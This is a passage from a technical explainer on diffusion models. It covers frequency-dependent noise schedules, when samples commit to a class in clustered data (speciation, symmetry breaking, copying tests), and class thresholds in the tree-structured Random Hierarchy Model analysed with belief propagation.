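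EqualSNR does better than the standard process when sampling uses few steps. With 50 steps, its best score on churches was 19.42, against 29.36 for the standard process. Falck and colleagues attribute the difference to the sampler's treatment of each reverse step's result as Gaussian. This approximation is accurate only if a single step adds little noise compared with the signal, and high frequencies have little signal. On CIFAR-10, they found that the departure from a Gaussian in the step nearest the clean image was about 60 times larger for a high frequency than for a low one under the standard process, and about equal under EqualSNR.

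The fine detail of standard samples is also easier to detect as fake than that of EqualSNR samples. Falck and colleagues summarised the high frequencies of each image with two numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to tell generated images from real ones. Its accuracy was 62% to 65% on the standard model's images and 52% on EqualSNR images, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mao and Li found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10 with noise that roughly matches the image spectrum. With 150 steps, their model scored 12.24 and a white-noise model scored 25.36. With 500 steps, the gap shrank to 11.96 against 13.02, as expected if white noise mainly makes sampling less efficient.

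Falck and colleagues also designed a process that destroys low frequencies first, so the model has to generate fine detail before large shapes. This process failed in numerous experiments, although they can't prove that no network could learn it. *Perceptually Aligning Representations of Music via Noise-Augmented Autoencoders* (2025) cites the failure as evidence that the order matters. The combined results support only the narrower claim that a model can do without coarse-to-fine generation, at least on small images, but that fine-to-coarse generation seems to work badly.

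Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026), in *WaiT for the Signal*, made the coarse-to-fine order stricter instead. They split each image into a half-size version and the fine differences needed to restore it. They found that in ordinary training, the noisy fine part reveals almost nothing about the clean one until the mixture is about 25% data and 75% noise by weight. This is consistent with the Wiener formula. In ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, the fine differences have standard deviations of at most about 0.19, so if the noise has a variance of 1, the multiplier at that point is at most about 0.4%.

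They therefore keep the fine part as pure noise until then and run the network only on the small picture, which requires a quarter of the usual tokens (the patches the network processes). When they varied the length of the delay, quality was best at this same point. With no delay, the method reduces to the standard model. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the delayed method reached an FID of 1.43, or 1.3 with the largest network, and cut sampling computation by up to half.

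This doesn't contradict the results of Falck and colleagues, who tested nothing larger than 128 × 128 pixels. Larger images have more fine detail to process while noise still hides it, so postponing that work saves more computation. *Ms. Forcing* (2026) applies the same idea to video, using coarser patches for noisier frames. This cuts the number of tokens by 45% in the group of frames being denoised, and the whole system generates video 39.6% faster than its predecessor.

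Both kinds of change can be useful, and the best one probably depends on the data. *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control* (Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2025) and *FANS* (ICLR Blogposts) both propose fitting the noise spectrum to the dataset. The order in which a network learns frequencies during training is a separate question, though Falck and colleagues note that a tendency to learn low frequencies first could also explain poor fine detail.

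### What separate frequencies leave out

The frequency account also gives an estimate of how much of a picture survives at the noise levels in the forward-backward experiments. Take a 256 × 256 image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and whose power falls as $1/f^2$. The multiplier then falls to one half at about $22\sqrt{r}$ cycles across the picture, where $r$ is the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel. At a ratio of 0.085, where ImageNet images probably lose their class, that is about six cycles, which a picture 12 pixels wide could show. A leopard's spots are probably finer than that, yet they survived on the butterfly in the example by Sclocchi and colleagues.

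At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.003, only about one cycle remains, which is little more than a shift from light to dark. Ho and colleagues still found that faces completed from the same noisy image at this level shared gender, pose and eyewear.

A denoiser can recover more by combining frequencies. Suppose that putting glasses on a face changes 9,000 of the picture's 196,608 colour values by 0.5 each. The squared changes add up to 2,250, and multiplying by the ratio of 0.003 gives about 6.8. The square root of that is 2.6, so the faces with and without glasses are 2.6 noise standard deviations apart, although nearly every individual frequency is weaker than the noise. A denoiser that knew the pattern exactly could tell the two faces apart about 90% of the time.

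The frequency account also implies that the patches that change in a forward-backward experiment grow steadily as the noise increases. Sclocchi and colleagues, by contrast, predict that in hierarchical data these patches are largest at the class transition.

When Ho and colleagues mixed pairs of noisy faces, eyewear did not blend as smoothly as pose and hairstyle. It would have if faces followed a Gaussian distribution. The result suggests that faces with and without glasses form separate clusters, which a Gaussian can't represent.

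## Clustered data and the moment a sample commits to a class

The frequency account leaves out data with separate classes, and the simplest such data consist of two points. As the noise falls, each sample settles on one point or the other. Physicists have extended the calculation for two points to images with thousands of pixels.

### Two data points

Suppose that half of the data have the value $+m$ and half have $-m$, and that the forward process adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ without shrinking the data. For a noisy reading $x$, the ideal denoiser is

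$$D(x) = m\tanh\!\left(\frac{m x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

which generalises the earlier one-pixel example. Without shrinkage, the score is $(D(x)-x)/\sigma^2$. The noisy density therefore has a peak or a valley wherever $D(x) = x$.

By symmetry, $x = 0$ is always such a point. Near 0, the denoiser's output rises with slope $m^2/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is larger than $m^2$, the slope is below 1 and the output equals $x$ only at 0. The density then has a single peak there, although no data lie at 0. If $\sigma^2$ is smaller than $m^2$, the output at first grows faster than $x$ in each direction and then levels off at $\pm m$, so it also equals $x$ once on each side of 0. The density then has two peaks with a valley between them.

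With $m = 1$, the peaks are at ±0.53 when the noise variance is 0.9 and at ±0.96 when it is 0.5. Causin and Marta (2026) calculate in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* that, just below the threshold, the peaks' distance from 0 grows as the square root of how far the variance has fallen below the threshold. The peaks therefore separate very quickly at first, even though the noise falls smoothly.

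### Symmetry breaking and chance

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compares this change to the magnetisation of iron. Hot iron has no overall magnetisation. When it cools, its atomic magnets line up in one direction, although the laws of physics are the same in every direction. In the two-point data, swapping $x$ for $-x$ leaves the density unchanged at every noise level. The distribution of samples therefore stays symmetric, even though each sample ends up on one side.

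Raya and Ambrogioni also explained why chance matters mainly near the threshold. At high noise, the drift (the predictable part of each sampling step) pulls every sample back towards 0, which undoes random displacements. At low noise, it pulls each sample towards the nearer data point, so random displacements again have little effect. Around the threshold, the pull towards 0 vanishes and then reverses, so a small random displacement grows. Which data point the sample reaches therefore depends almost entirely on the noise the sampler adds near the threshold. For the same reason, sampling can start late with little loss of quality.

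With the deterministic sampler, the sign of the starting value determines the outcome. Errors in the learned score can also grow near the boundary, and Sarkar (2026) calculates in *Score Shocks* that this growth is exponential.

For larger datasets, Raya and Ambrogioni proved that at least one such instability must occur if the data points are centred on zero and all have the same length. They sum the curvature over all directions, so their proof gives only a noise level by which the first instability must have happened. For images whose pixels have variance 1, that level is a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.71, regardless of image size. The first split can happen at much higher noise, because a direction in which the data vary a lot becomes unstable long before the average direction does.

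### Thousands of pixels

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in high dimensions. Their main example has two equally large Gaussian clusters, centred on $+\vec m$ and $-\vec m$, where $\vec m$ is now a list of $d$ numbers. Each number contributes about 1 to the squared length of $\vec m$, which is therefore about $d$. They measure noise by a time $t$ with $a = e^{-2t}$, so $t = 0$ is a clean image and large $t$ is nearly pure noise.

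Only the sample's position along the line through the two centres determines its cluster. Biroli and colleagues derived an equation for this position, which behaves like a ball that random kicks push around a landscape. At high noise the landscape has one valley. Later it has two, and the ridge between them soon becomes too high to cross. They place the change, which they call speciation, at

$$\Lambda e^{-2t} = 1$$

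where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, meaning the variance in the direction in which the data vary most. The left side is the variance that the classes still contribute after the data have shrunk, and the right side is approximately the variance of the noise.

For the two clusters, $\Lambda$ is about $d$, which gives $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log d$ (using the natural logarithm). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ values, so $t$ is about 4.0, and each value contains about 1/3,000 as much signal as noise. On the linear schedule with 1,000 steps, this time corresponds to about step 890. As in the example of the glasses, the denoiser has to add up weak evidence from the whole image.

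Biroli and colleagues therefore divide generation into three regimes. At first a sample has no class. Then it has a class but could still become many different images. Finally, if the model fits its training set perfectly, the sample collapses onto one training example.

The criterion uses only the covariance, which can't show whether the data form clusters. The noise level it gives is also where the multiplier for the leading principal component reaches one half in Wang and Vastola's Gaussian solution. For data with a single Gaussian peak, the formula still gives a time, although there are no classes to choose between. Biroli and colleagues derived the formula by approximating the log-density at high noise and finding where its curvature at the centre changes sign, but for a single Gaussian the exact curvature never changes sign. They state that the method assumes the data fall into two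 very different classes whose difference produces the one large eigenvalue.

### Copying a half-finished sample

To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues ran the reverse process down to time $t$, copied the sample, finished both copies with independent noise and checked whether they ended in the same class. For an ideal model, the probability that the copies agree equals the probability that the class survives a forward-backward experiment. With two equally common classes, this probability rises from 0.5 at high noise to 1 at low noise. For the two Gaussian clusters with large $d$, it is 0.775 at the predicted time.

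They then trained models on two classes at a time from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes and objects). The ImageNet pair was pandas and seashores. A classifier with more than 95% accuracy assigned classes to the finished images. The table compares their predicted times with $\tfrac{1}{2}\log d$, the value for ideal clusters.

| Dataset | Values per image, $d$ | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log d$ |
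|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 4.01 |
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 3.32 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 4.01 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 4.71 |

Biroli and colleagues plot agreement against time divided by the predicted time. On this scale, the curves for all five datasets look much alike and change around the predicted point. This is good evidence for the general picture, but the paper doesn't list the measured times, so the size of the errors is unclear.

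The real datasets are far from ideal clusters. The predicted ratio for the CIFAR-10 pair is about 0.064, nearly 200 times the 1/3,000 for ideal clusters of the same dimension. Real classes differ much less consistently from pixel to pixel. The dependence on image size still holds, though. Going from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels multiplies $d$ by 4 and $\Lambda$ by 3.97, and increases the predicted time by 0.69, half the logarithm of 4.

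The number 1 in the criterion is a convention. Biroli and colleagues point out that when $\Lambda$ is large, using another constant of similar size would shift the predicted time by only a small fraction. But $\Lambda$ isn't very large in these datasets. Replacing 1 with 1/2 adds 0.35 to the predicted time, which is 17% of the prediction for LSUN and 62% for the small ImageNet pictures.

### How wide is the window?

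Biroli and colleagues show that in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, agreement jumps from 0.5 to 1 at a single value of $t/t_S$, where $t_S$ is the predicted time. For finite $d$ the change takes place over a range of noise levels. The two-point example gives its width exactly, because agreement depends only on the separation ratio $m^2/\sigma^2$. (For wider clusters, $\sigma^2$ includes the spread within each cluster.)

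The table below also shows how much of the variance in the data the denoiser recovers on average. The last column gives the same quantity for a single Gaussian with the same variance as the two points, calculated with the multiplier from the frequency account.

| Separation ratio | Chance that two copies agree | Variance recovered, two points | Variance recovered, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
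| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.91 |

The recovery curves for the two points and for a smooth quantity are almost the same up to a separation ratio of about 1. Above 1 they diverge, because a choice between two values soon becomes certain, while an estimate of a continuous value keeps improving slowly. Clusters therefore make only the end of the transition abrupt.

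Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.97 while the separation ratio grows 16-fold, regardless of dimension. In the time variable used by Biroli and colleagues, a 16-fold increase always takes 1.39 units. The transition looks sharper in high dimensions because $t_S$ grows, so those 1.39 units are a smaller share of it. That share shrinks slowly, from 35% at 3,072 dimensions to 20% at a million, and it would take about a trillion dimensions to reach 10%. Plotted against the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, the transition has the same width in any number of dimensions.

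Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical Windows*, proved bounds on such windows without taking the number of dimensions to infinity. Sarkar notes that this complements the analysis by Biroli and colleagues. The bounds depend on the distances between and within groups of clusters. If three data points lie at −10, 9 and 11, a sample chooses between the left point and the right-hand pair when the noise has a standard deviation of around 10, and between 9 and 11 only when it is around 1. Nested clusters therefore give a series of separate decisions, from the broadest to the finest.

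*Blink of an Eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a more general account that also covers language models that write one word at a time. It compares two groups of possible outputs after the process has hidden part of the information about them. While the two groups look nearly identical, the choice between them remains open, and once they hardly overlap, it has been made. For two points with a separation ratio of 0.01, the noisy distributions differ by only 8% in total variation distance, which is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for ones that never overlap. At a ratio of 9, they differ by 99.7%. The argument doesn't need Gaussian clusters, so it explains why narrow windows occur in many kinds of generator.

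### Data made of discrete symbols

Discrete data have no small displacements that could grow, so it isn't obvious that the same theory applies. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, tested it on lists of +1s and −1s from two classes with opposite averages. Their forward process flips entries at random. If $\Theta$ is the remaining correlation between a noisy entry and its original, speciation happens at about

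$$\Theta^2 \Lambda = 1$$

This matches the continuous case, where the shrinkage factor $e^{-t}$ takes the place of $\Theta$.

One experiment used a discrete diffusion model with 500 steps, trained on black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 8. For these images $\Lambda$ is 32.77, so speciation should occur at step 294. At that step of the noising process, about 41% of the pixels differ from the original image, compared with 50% for pure noise. Generated samples of the two digits started to diverge near that step. However, the model received the digit as a label, so this test shows when the label starts to make a visible difference, not when an unlabelled sample becomes committed to a digit.

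The copying test addresses that question more directly. Takahashi and colleagues calculated agreement directly from the training images for three pairs of digits, and the three curves crossed at the predicted time. This result supports the formula as a description of the data, but it doesn't test a trained network.

They also varied the mixture of classes in artificial data. At the predicted time, agreement was 0.770 for an equal mixture and 0.967 when one class made up 90% of the data. Two independent draws from the 90/10 mixture would agree with probability 0.82 by chance, so a fixed cut-off for agreement isn't comparable across mixtures.

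The eigenvalue criterion also requires the classes to have different averages. Takahashi and colleagues describe a more general criterion from earlier work, which compares the average evidence in the noisy data for one class over another with the typical random fluctuation in that evidence. It works for any number of classes, and for classes with identical averages that differ only in how their entries vary together.

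### Several definitions, several thresholds

Researchers define the moment a sample commits to a class in different ways. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (Lu and Tang, 2026) uses the point at which the curvature of the log-density changes sign. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen, 2026) uses the point at which the sampler's drift acquires new resting points. These definitions give different moments even when the dataset has only two points.

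Causin and Marta attribute the difference to the reverse drift. In a process that shrinks the data as it adds noise, this drift contains the score plus a term that undoes the shrinkage. The extra term pushes samples outwards, so the drift can start to push them away from 0 while the density still peaks there. The table gives the noise variance at each threshold for data at ±1, relative to the unshrunk data. It covers two processes, with noise variances of 1 and 2 at the end of the forward process.

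| Definition of the threshold | Final variance 1 | Final variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic sampler's drift pushes away from 0 | at every noise level | 2 |
| Random sampler's drift pushes away from 0 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Density changes from one peak to two | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies agree 95% of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The critical value of 1.41 is the one Raya and Ambrogioni found, which they express as a signal strength of 0.6436. The drift thresholds depend on the sampler and the final variance, although both samplers generate the same distribution. If the process adds noise without shrinking the data, the drift threshold equals the density threshold. The density threshold doesn't change with the sampler or with rescaling, but it describes the shape of the distribution, not which class a given sample will end up in. When the density splits, two copies of a sample still end up in different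 classes 22.5% of the time.

Agreement between copies is the only one of these measures that concerns finished samples, but it requires choosing a cut-off. The test is also useless with a deterministic sampler, because two copies of the same state always give the same result.

The spread within clusters adds another discrepancy. Causin and Marta show that if each cluster has variance $c$ along the line between the centres, the density splits at noise variance $m^2 - c$, and never splits if $c$ is at least $m^2$. But if this line is the direction of greatest variance, $\Lambda$ equals $m^2 + c$. With $m^2 = 4$ and $c = 3$, the density splits at a noise variance of 1, while the leading principal component reaches its half-way point at 7. The two results are nearly the same for the high-dimensional clusters that Biroli and colleagues study, where $m^2$ is about $d$ and $c$ is about 1.

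Changing the forward process can also shift the timing. Lu and Tang add a rotating component to the drift that leaves the final noise distribution unchanged, and find that it can make speciation happen sooner. Albrychiewicz and colleagues model two linked outputs, such as an image and its soundtrack, and predict that what the outputs share settles before their differences do. They found this gap in commitment times when they generated pairs of MNIST digits with linked noise.

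### A new peak beside the old one

The symmetric split requires perfectly balanced data. If 60% of the data are at +1 and 40% at −1, the density at very high noise has a single peak near the average, 0.2. As the noise falls, this peak drifts towards +1 without splitting. When the noise variance reaches 0.67, the peak is at 0.92, and a second peak appears at −0.57. Even a mixture of 51% and 49% lowers this threshold from 1, its value for balanced data, to 0.91.

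Causin and Marta prove that when the data have no exact mirror symmetry, a new peak generally appears some distance from an existing one, which remains. Near perfect balance, the threshold shifts as the two-thirds power of the imbalance, so a small difference in the mixture has a large effect. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), also by Causin and Marta, gives a simpler, one-dimensional version in which a slight asymmetry in the equation turns a split into the appearance of a new peak.

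They tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They took 1,000 images from each of two classes and reduced every image to its first 30 principal components, which kept 85% to 88% of the variance. They could then calculate the exact score for these points and track the peaks of the noisy density as the noise fell.

For trousers and sneakers, a new peak appeared beside the old one at a noise variance of 20.54, almost exactly along the line between the two class averages. Sneakers made up 26% of the probability at one peak and 82% at the other, so the peaks largely corresponded to classes but were still quite mixed.

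For pullovers and coats, the new peak appeared at 6.76, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the line between the class averages, and each peak contained a large share of both classes. Coats varied more among themselves than they differed from pullovers, so the density first separated garments by shape. The first split in the data therefore need not match the labels people use.

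In both cases, the measured coefficients matched the appearance of a new peak, not a symmetric split. As a control, Causin and Marta added a mirror image of every data point, and the density then split symmetrically, as the theory predicts.

They also trained six small networks on the trousers and sneakers. In four of them, the second peak appeared at variances between 20.05 and 22.91, close to the exact value. The two smallest networks had score errors of only 4% to 5% at the critical point, but they produced no second peak at any variance from a third of the exact value to three times it. Their errors were concentrated along the direction of the split, and to a first approximation only errors in that direction move the threshold, so a network can fail to separate two classes even when its average error is low.

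These tests cover only pairs of classes in 30 dimensions and small networks. The theory also describes the density at a fixed noise level, whereas a real sample moves as the noise falls. In 30 dimensions a noisy sample is rarely close to a peak, so the appearance of a new peak does not by itself show when a sample commits.

Peaks may also appear one after another. Causin and Marta suggest that near the boundary between two dominant clusters, the other clusters hardly matter, so a dataset with many classes would usually separate through a series of two-way choices. Symmetry can produce exceptions. For example, if the data lie evenly around a circle of radius $r$, the central peak turns into a complete ring when the noise variance falls to $r^2/2$.

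### Parts and levels

Cluster models explain why a sample can commit to a class over a limited range of noise levels, but they predict the wrong order for the disappearance of features as noise increases. In the high-dimensional clusters of Biroli and colleagues, all $d$ values contribute to the class, so it survives until the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about $1/d$. The details that distinguish members of a cluster have a variance of about 1 in each direction, so they disappear earlier, at a ratio of about 1.

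The ImageNet experiments of Sclocchi and colleagues contradict this order, because at high noise the class scores changed more than the early classifier layers.

Nested clusters can represent levels, such as animals and vehicles first and then leopards and jaguars. But each class is still a separate cloud of points, so nested clusters cannot represent a part that several classes share. When the leopard became a butterfly, it kept its black spots, so the spots must be able to exist without the leopard class. To allow this, a model needs classes made of parts, and parts made of smaller parts that many classes can share.

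## Tree-structured data and a sharp threshold for the class

Grammars describe how to build large things from small, shared parts. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun, and so on down to single words. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) used this idea to study classification with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial data source whose rules are drawn at random. Sclocchi and colleagues then showed that when the trees are deep, an ideal denoiser loses the class at a threshold noise level but loses the small parts gradually as noise increases.

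### The Random Hierarchy Model

The model has four parameters. Each level has a vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each symbol has $m$ rules, and each rule rewrites it as a string of $s$ symbols from the level below. These $m$ strings are called synonyms. After $L$ levels of rewriting, a class becomes $d = s^L$ visible symbols.

The experimenter draws the rules once, at random, and keeps them fixed. To generate an example, a program picks a class, replaces it with one of its $m$ strings, replaces each symbol in that string in the same way, and continues to the bottom of the tree. Two different symbols can never produce the same string, so a clean example always reveals its class.

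A small case with $v = 4$, $m = 2$, $s = 2$ and $L = 2$ has four classes (P to S), four parts (A to D) and four visible symbols (1 to 4). One possible set of rules is:

| Class | Becomes | Part | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | AB or CA | A | 12 or 43 |
| Q | AC or DB | B | 31 or 24 |
| R | BA or DD | C | 11 or 34 |
| S | BC or CD | D | 42 or 23 |

Starting from P, the program might choose AB, then 12 for A and 31 for B, which gives 1231. The tree has P at the top, A and B below it, and the four visible symbols at the bottom. Part A can also occur in classes Q and R.

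Each class can produce $m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ different examples, which is $2^3 = 8$ here. The four classes together produce 32 of the 256 possible strings of four symbols. This fraction is much smaller in larger trees. With $v = 32$, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 10$, an example has 1,024 visible symbols, and only about one string in $10^{616}$ follows the rules.

### Belief propagation

The ideal denoiser averages over all the clean examples, but each class has $8^{1023}$ of them, too many to list. Belief propagation, an algorithm for tree-shaped probability models, computes this average exactly by passing lists of probabilities (called messages) once up the tree and once down.

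It starts at the visible symbols. To add Gaussian noise to a symbol, Sclocchi and colleagues write it as a list of zeros with a single 1. If $x_g$ is the noisy value in the position for symbol $g$, the probability of that symbol, judged from this position alone, is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{a}}{1-a}\,x_g\right)$$

These probabilities form the first upward messages. The algorithm then computes a message $U$ for each parent $y$, by adding up the support for each of its strings:

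$$U(y) \propto \sum_{y \to x_1 \dots x_s} U(x_1)\cdots U(x_s)$$

Strings that no rule produces contribute nothing. At the top, the message gives the probability of each class. The downward pass then combines the message from the parent with the upward messages from a symbol's siblings:

$$D(x_1) \propto \sum_{y \to x_1 \dots x_s} D(y)\,U(x_2)\cdots U(x_s)$$

The sum covers every rule that has $x_1$ in the first position, and the other positions work the same way. The probability of a symbol given the whole noisy example is proportional to $U \times D$. At the bottom of the tree, these probabilities are the output of the ideal denoiser, as in masked diffusion.

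Suppose masking has hidden the second and fourth symbols of 1231, leaving "1 ? 3 ?". Going up, a pair that starts with 1 must be 12 or 11, so the first part is A or C with equal probability. A pair that starts with 3 must be 31 or 34, so the second part is B or C. Of the four combinations, only AB and AC follow the rules, so the class is P or Q with equal probability. Going down, the first part must be A in both cases, so the first hidden symbol is a 2. The second hidden symbol is equally likely to be 1 or 4.

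A forward-backward experiment on 1231 would therefore return either the original or 1234, which belongs to class Q. If it returns 1234, the class has changed but the part 12 is intact, just as the leopard that became a butterfly kept its spots.

### The map from one level to the next

To find out when the class survives in a large tree, Sclocchi and colleagues simplify the noise. They assign the same uncertainty to every visible symbol, controlled by a noise fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The correct symbol has probability

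$$p = 1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{v}$$

and each of the other symbols has probability $\epsilon/v$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the example is fully known, and at $\epsilon = 1$ all symbols are equally likely.

Consider one parent and its $s$ children. The correct string has probability $p^s$, and the wrong strings share the remaining $1 - p^s$. Because the rules are random, only a fraction of the wrong strings follows any rule. On average, this fraction is

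$$f = \frac{mv - 1}{v^s - 1} \approx \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

The algorithm discards the strings that break the rules. This leaves a weight of $p^s$ for the correct string and $f(1-p^s)$ for the wrong ones. Some of the wrong strings are harmless, because $m - 1$ of the $mv - 1$ are synonyms of the correct string and lead to the same parent. The probability of the correct parent is therefore

$$p' = F(p) = \frac{p^s + f\,\dfrac{m-1}{mv-1}\,(1-p^s)}{p^s + f\,(1-p^s)}$$

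On average, the wrong parents share the remainder equally, so the parent's message has the same form as its children's. The same map then applies at the next level up, and applying it $L$ times gives the probability of the correct class. The derivation uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces every message with its average over random rules and ignores fluctuations. Sclocchi and colleagues compared this approximation with exact belief propagation on a ten-level tree and found excellent agreement.

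### Why the threshold needs $sf$ below 1

Suppose each child has a small probability $\delta$ of being wrong. A string of $s$ children then contains an error with probability about $s\delta$. The error reaches the parent only if the corrupted string follows a rule, which has probability about $f$. The parent is therefore wrong with probability about $sf\delta$.

If $sf$ is 0.5, the error halves at every level and is about 1,000 times smaller after ten, because the siblings correct it, much as the rest of a word lets a reader correct a misprint. If $sf$ is 1.5, the error grows by 50% at every level, and in a deep enough tree even slight noise at the bottom destroys the information about the class. The map then has only two fixed points (values it leaves unchanged). Certainty ($p = 1$) is unstable and pure chance ($p = 1/v$) is stable, so every starting value below 1 drifts down to chance.

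When $sf$ is below 1, certainty is stable as well. Chance stays stable because weak evidence fades on the way up. Near $1/v$, the map multiplies any small advantage of the correct symbol by about $s/m$, which is 0.25 for $s = 2$ and $m = 8$. Between the two stable points lies an unstable one, and this is the threshold. Values above it climb to certainty, and values below it sink to chance. (If symbols have fewer synonyms than children, so that $s/m$ is above 1, the map has no threshold, and the class is recoverable at any noise fraction below 1 in a deep enough tree.)

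For the case that Sclocchi and colleagues simulate, $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, $f$ is 0.25 and $sf$ is 0.5. The unstable point is at $p \approx 0.293$, which corresponds to a noise fraction of about 0.73. Starting from slightly above and slightly below it gives:

| Levels up | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.049 |
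| 15 | 0.958 | 0.031 |

The first step from 0.30 is

$$F(0.30) = \frac{0.09 + 0.25 \times \frac{7}{255} \times 0.91}{0.09 + 0.25 \times 0.91} = \frac{0.0962}{0.3175} = 0.303$$

The two starting points differ by only 0.02 in the noise fraction. After 15 levels, the correct class is almost certain in one case and has a probability of 1/32, the chance level, in the other.

For rules that produce pairs, the equation has an exact solution. Without rounding $f$, the unstable point is

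$$p^* = \frac{m-1}{v-m}$$

which is 7/24, or 0.292, in this example. The table below uses this formula to show how the threshold changes with the number of rules when $v = 32$.

| Rules per symbol, $m$ | $sf$ | Unstable point $p^*$ | Threshold noise fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.25 | none | none |

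With more rules, more of the corrupted strings are legal, so the data tolerate less noise. A small threshold remains at $sf = 1$ because some errors produce harmless synonyms, which raises the exact limit to about 1.03 here. Sclocchi and colleagues mapped the same boundary by running belief propagation on one ten-level set of rules for each setting, and the theory closely predicted it.

### How the value depends on the type of noise

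The simplified noise is easier to deal with than Gaussian noise because the correct symbol always remains the most probable. At the threshold, its probability is only 0.29, but each of the other 31 symbols has a probability of about 0.02. Under Gaussian noise, the most probable symbol is sometimes wrong. To check the approximation, Sclocchi and colleagues simulated Gaussian diffusion on the same data and converted each diffusion time into an average noise fraction. The curves for the different levels had a similar shape.

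A threshold also appears with other types of noise, but its position can differ greatly. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi and colleagues used the same $v$, $m$ and $s$ with nine levels. The transition occurred at a noise fraction of about 0.74 with the simplified noise, but when they masked symbols instead, it occurred with only about 30% of them hidden. At that point 70% of the symbols are known for certain, so the average probability of the correct symbol is about 0.71, far above 0.29. This is probably because a masked symbol gives no evidence, whereas the simplified noise leaves some in every position.

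### Why the class jumps and the curves cross

In a ten-level tree, applying $F$ ten times gives the probability of the correct class. Near the unstable point, each application multiplies the distance from that point by about 1.44. Ten applications multiply it by about 39, so a small change in the noise at the bottom becomes a large change at the top. A visible symbol, by contrast, is inferred from its own noisy reading, which gets worse smoothly as the noise increases, and from its nearest relatives in the tree.

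The table gives the average probability of the correct value, for the class and for a visible symbol, after combining upward and downward messages. The values come from the formulas of Sclocchi and colleagues for $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$.

| Noise fraction | Class, 3 levels | Class, 10 levels | Visible symbol, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
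| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

As the noise fraction rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the probability of correctly identifying the class in the ten-level tree falls from near certainty almost to chance, while the probability for a visible symbol falls only from 0.89 to 0.66.

The order of the last two columns also reverses. Below the threshold, certainty increases with each step up the tree, so the class is the best-preserved feature. Visible symbols can still change, because a part can turn into one of its synonyms without affecting anything above it. Above the threshold, certainty decreases with each step up, so the class is lost first and the visible symbols are best preserved. The ConvNeXt layers showed the same reversal on ImageNet.

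### A check with a trained classifier

The ImageNet experiment measured the layers of a classifier, while the theory concerns hidden symbols in a tree. To connect the two, Sclocchi and colleagues trained a classifier on data from the Random Hierarchy Model with $v = 16$, $m = 4$, $s = 2$ and $L = 7$, so each example had 128 visible symbols. The classifier was a seven-layer convolutional network, with one layer for each level of the tree. After training on 300,000 examples, it classified 99.2% of new ones correctly.

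They then corrupted held-out examples and restored them with belief propagation. They drew a class from its probabilities given the noisy example, updated the messages to reflect this choice, drew a symbol one level down, and continued to the bottom. As on ImageNet, they compared each network layer's activations for the original and restored examples. The curves crossed in the same way as the probabilities in the tree.

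This supports using a classifier's layers as a stand-in for levels of meaning, at least when the network's structure matches the data. ConvNeXt's structure does not match photographs in this way, and nobody knows the true hierarchy of a photograph.

Sclocchi and colleagues argue that Gaussian clusters, which have no shared parts, can't produce this crossing, and their two-cluster control showed none. Alessandro Favero, a co-author, extends the argument to Gaussian random fields in the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. These fields can match the tree data's correlations between pairs of symbols, but they lack the higher-order correlations that hidden symbols create.

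### Can a trained network do this?

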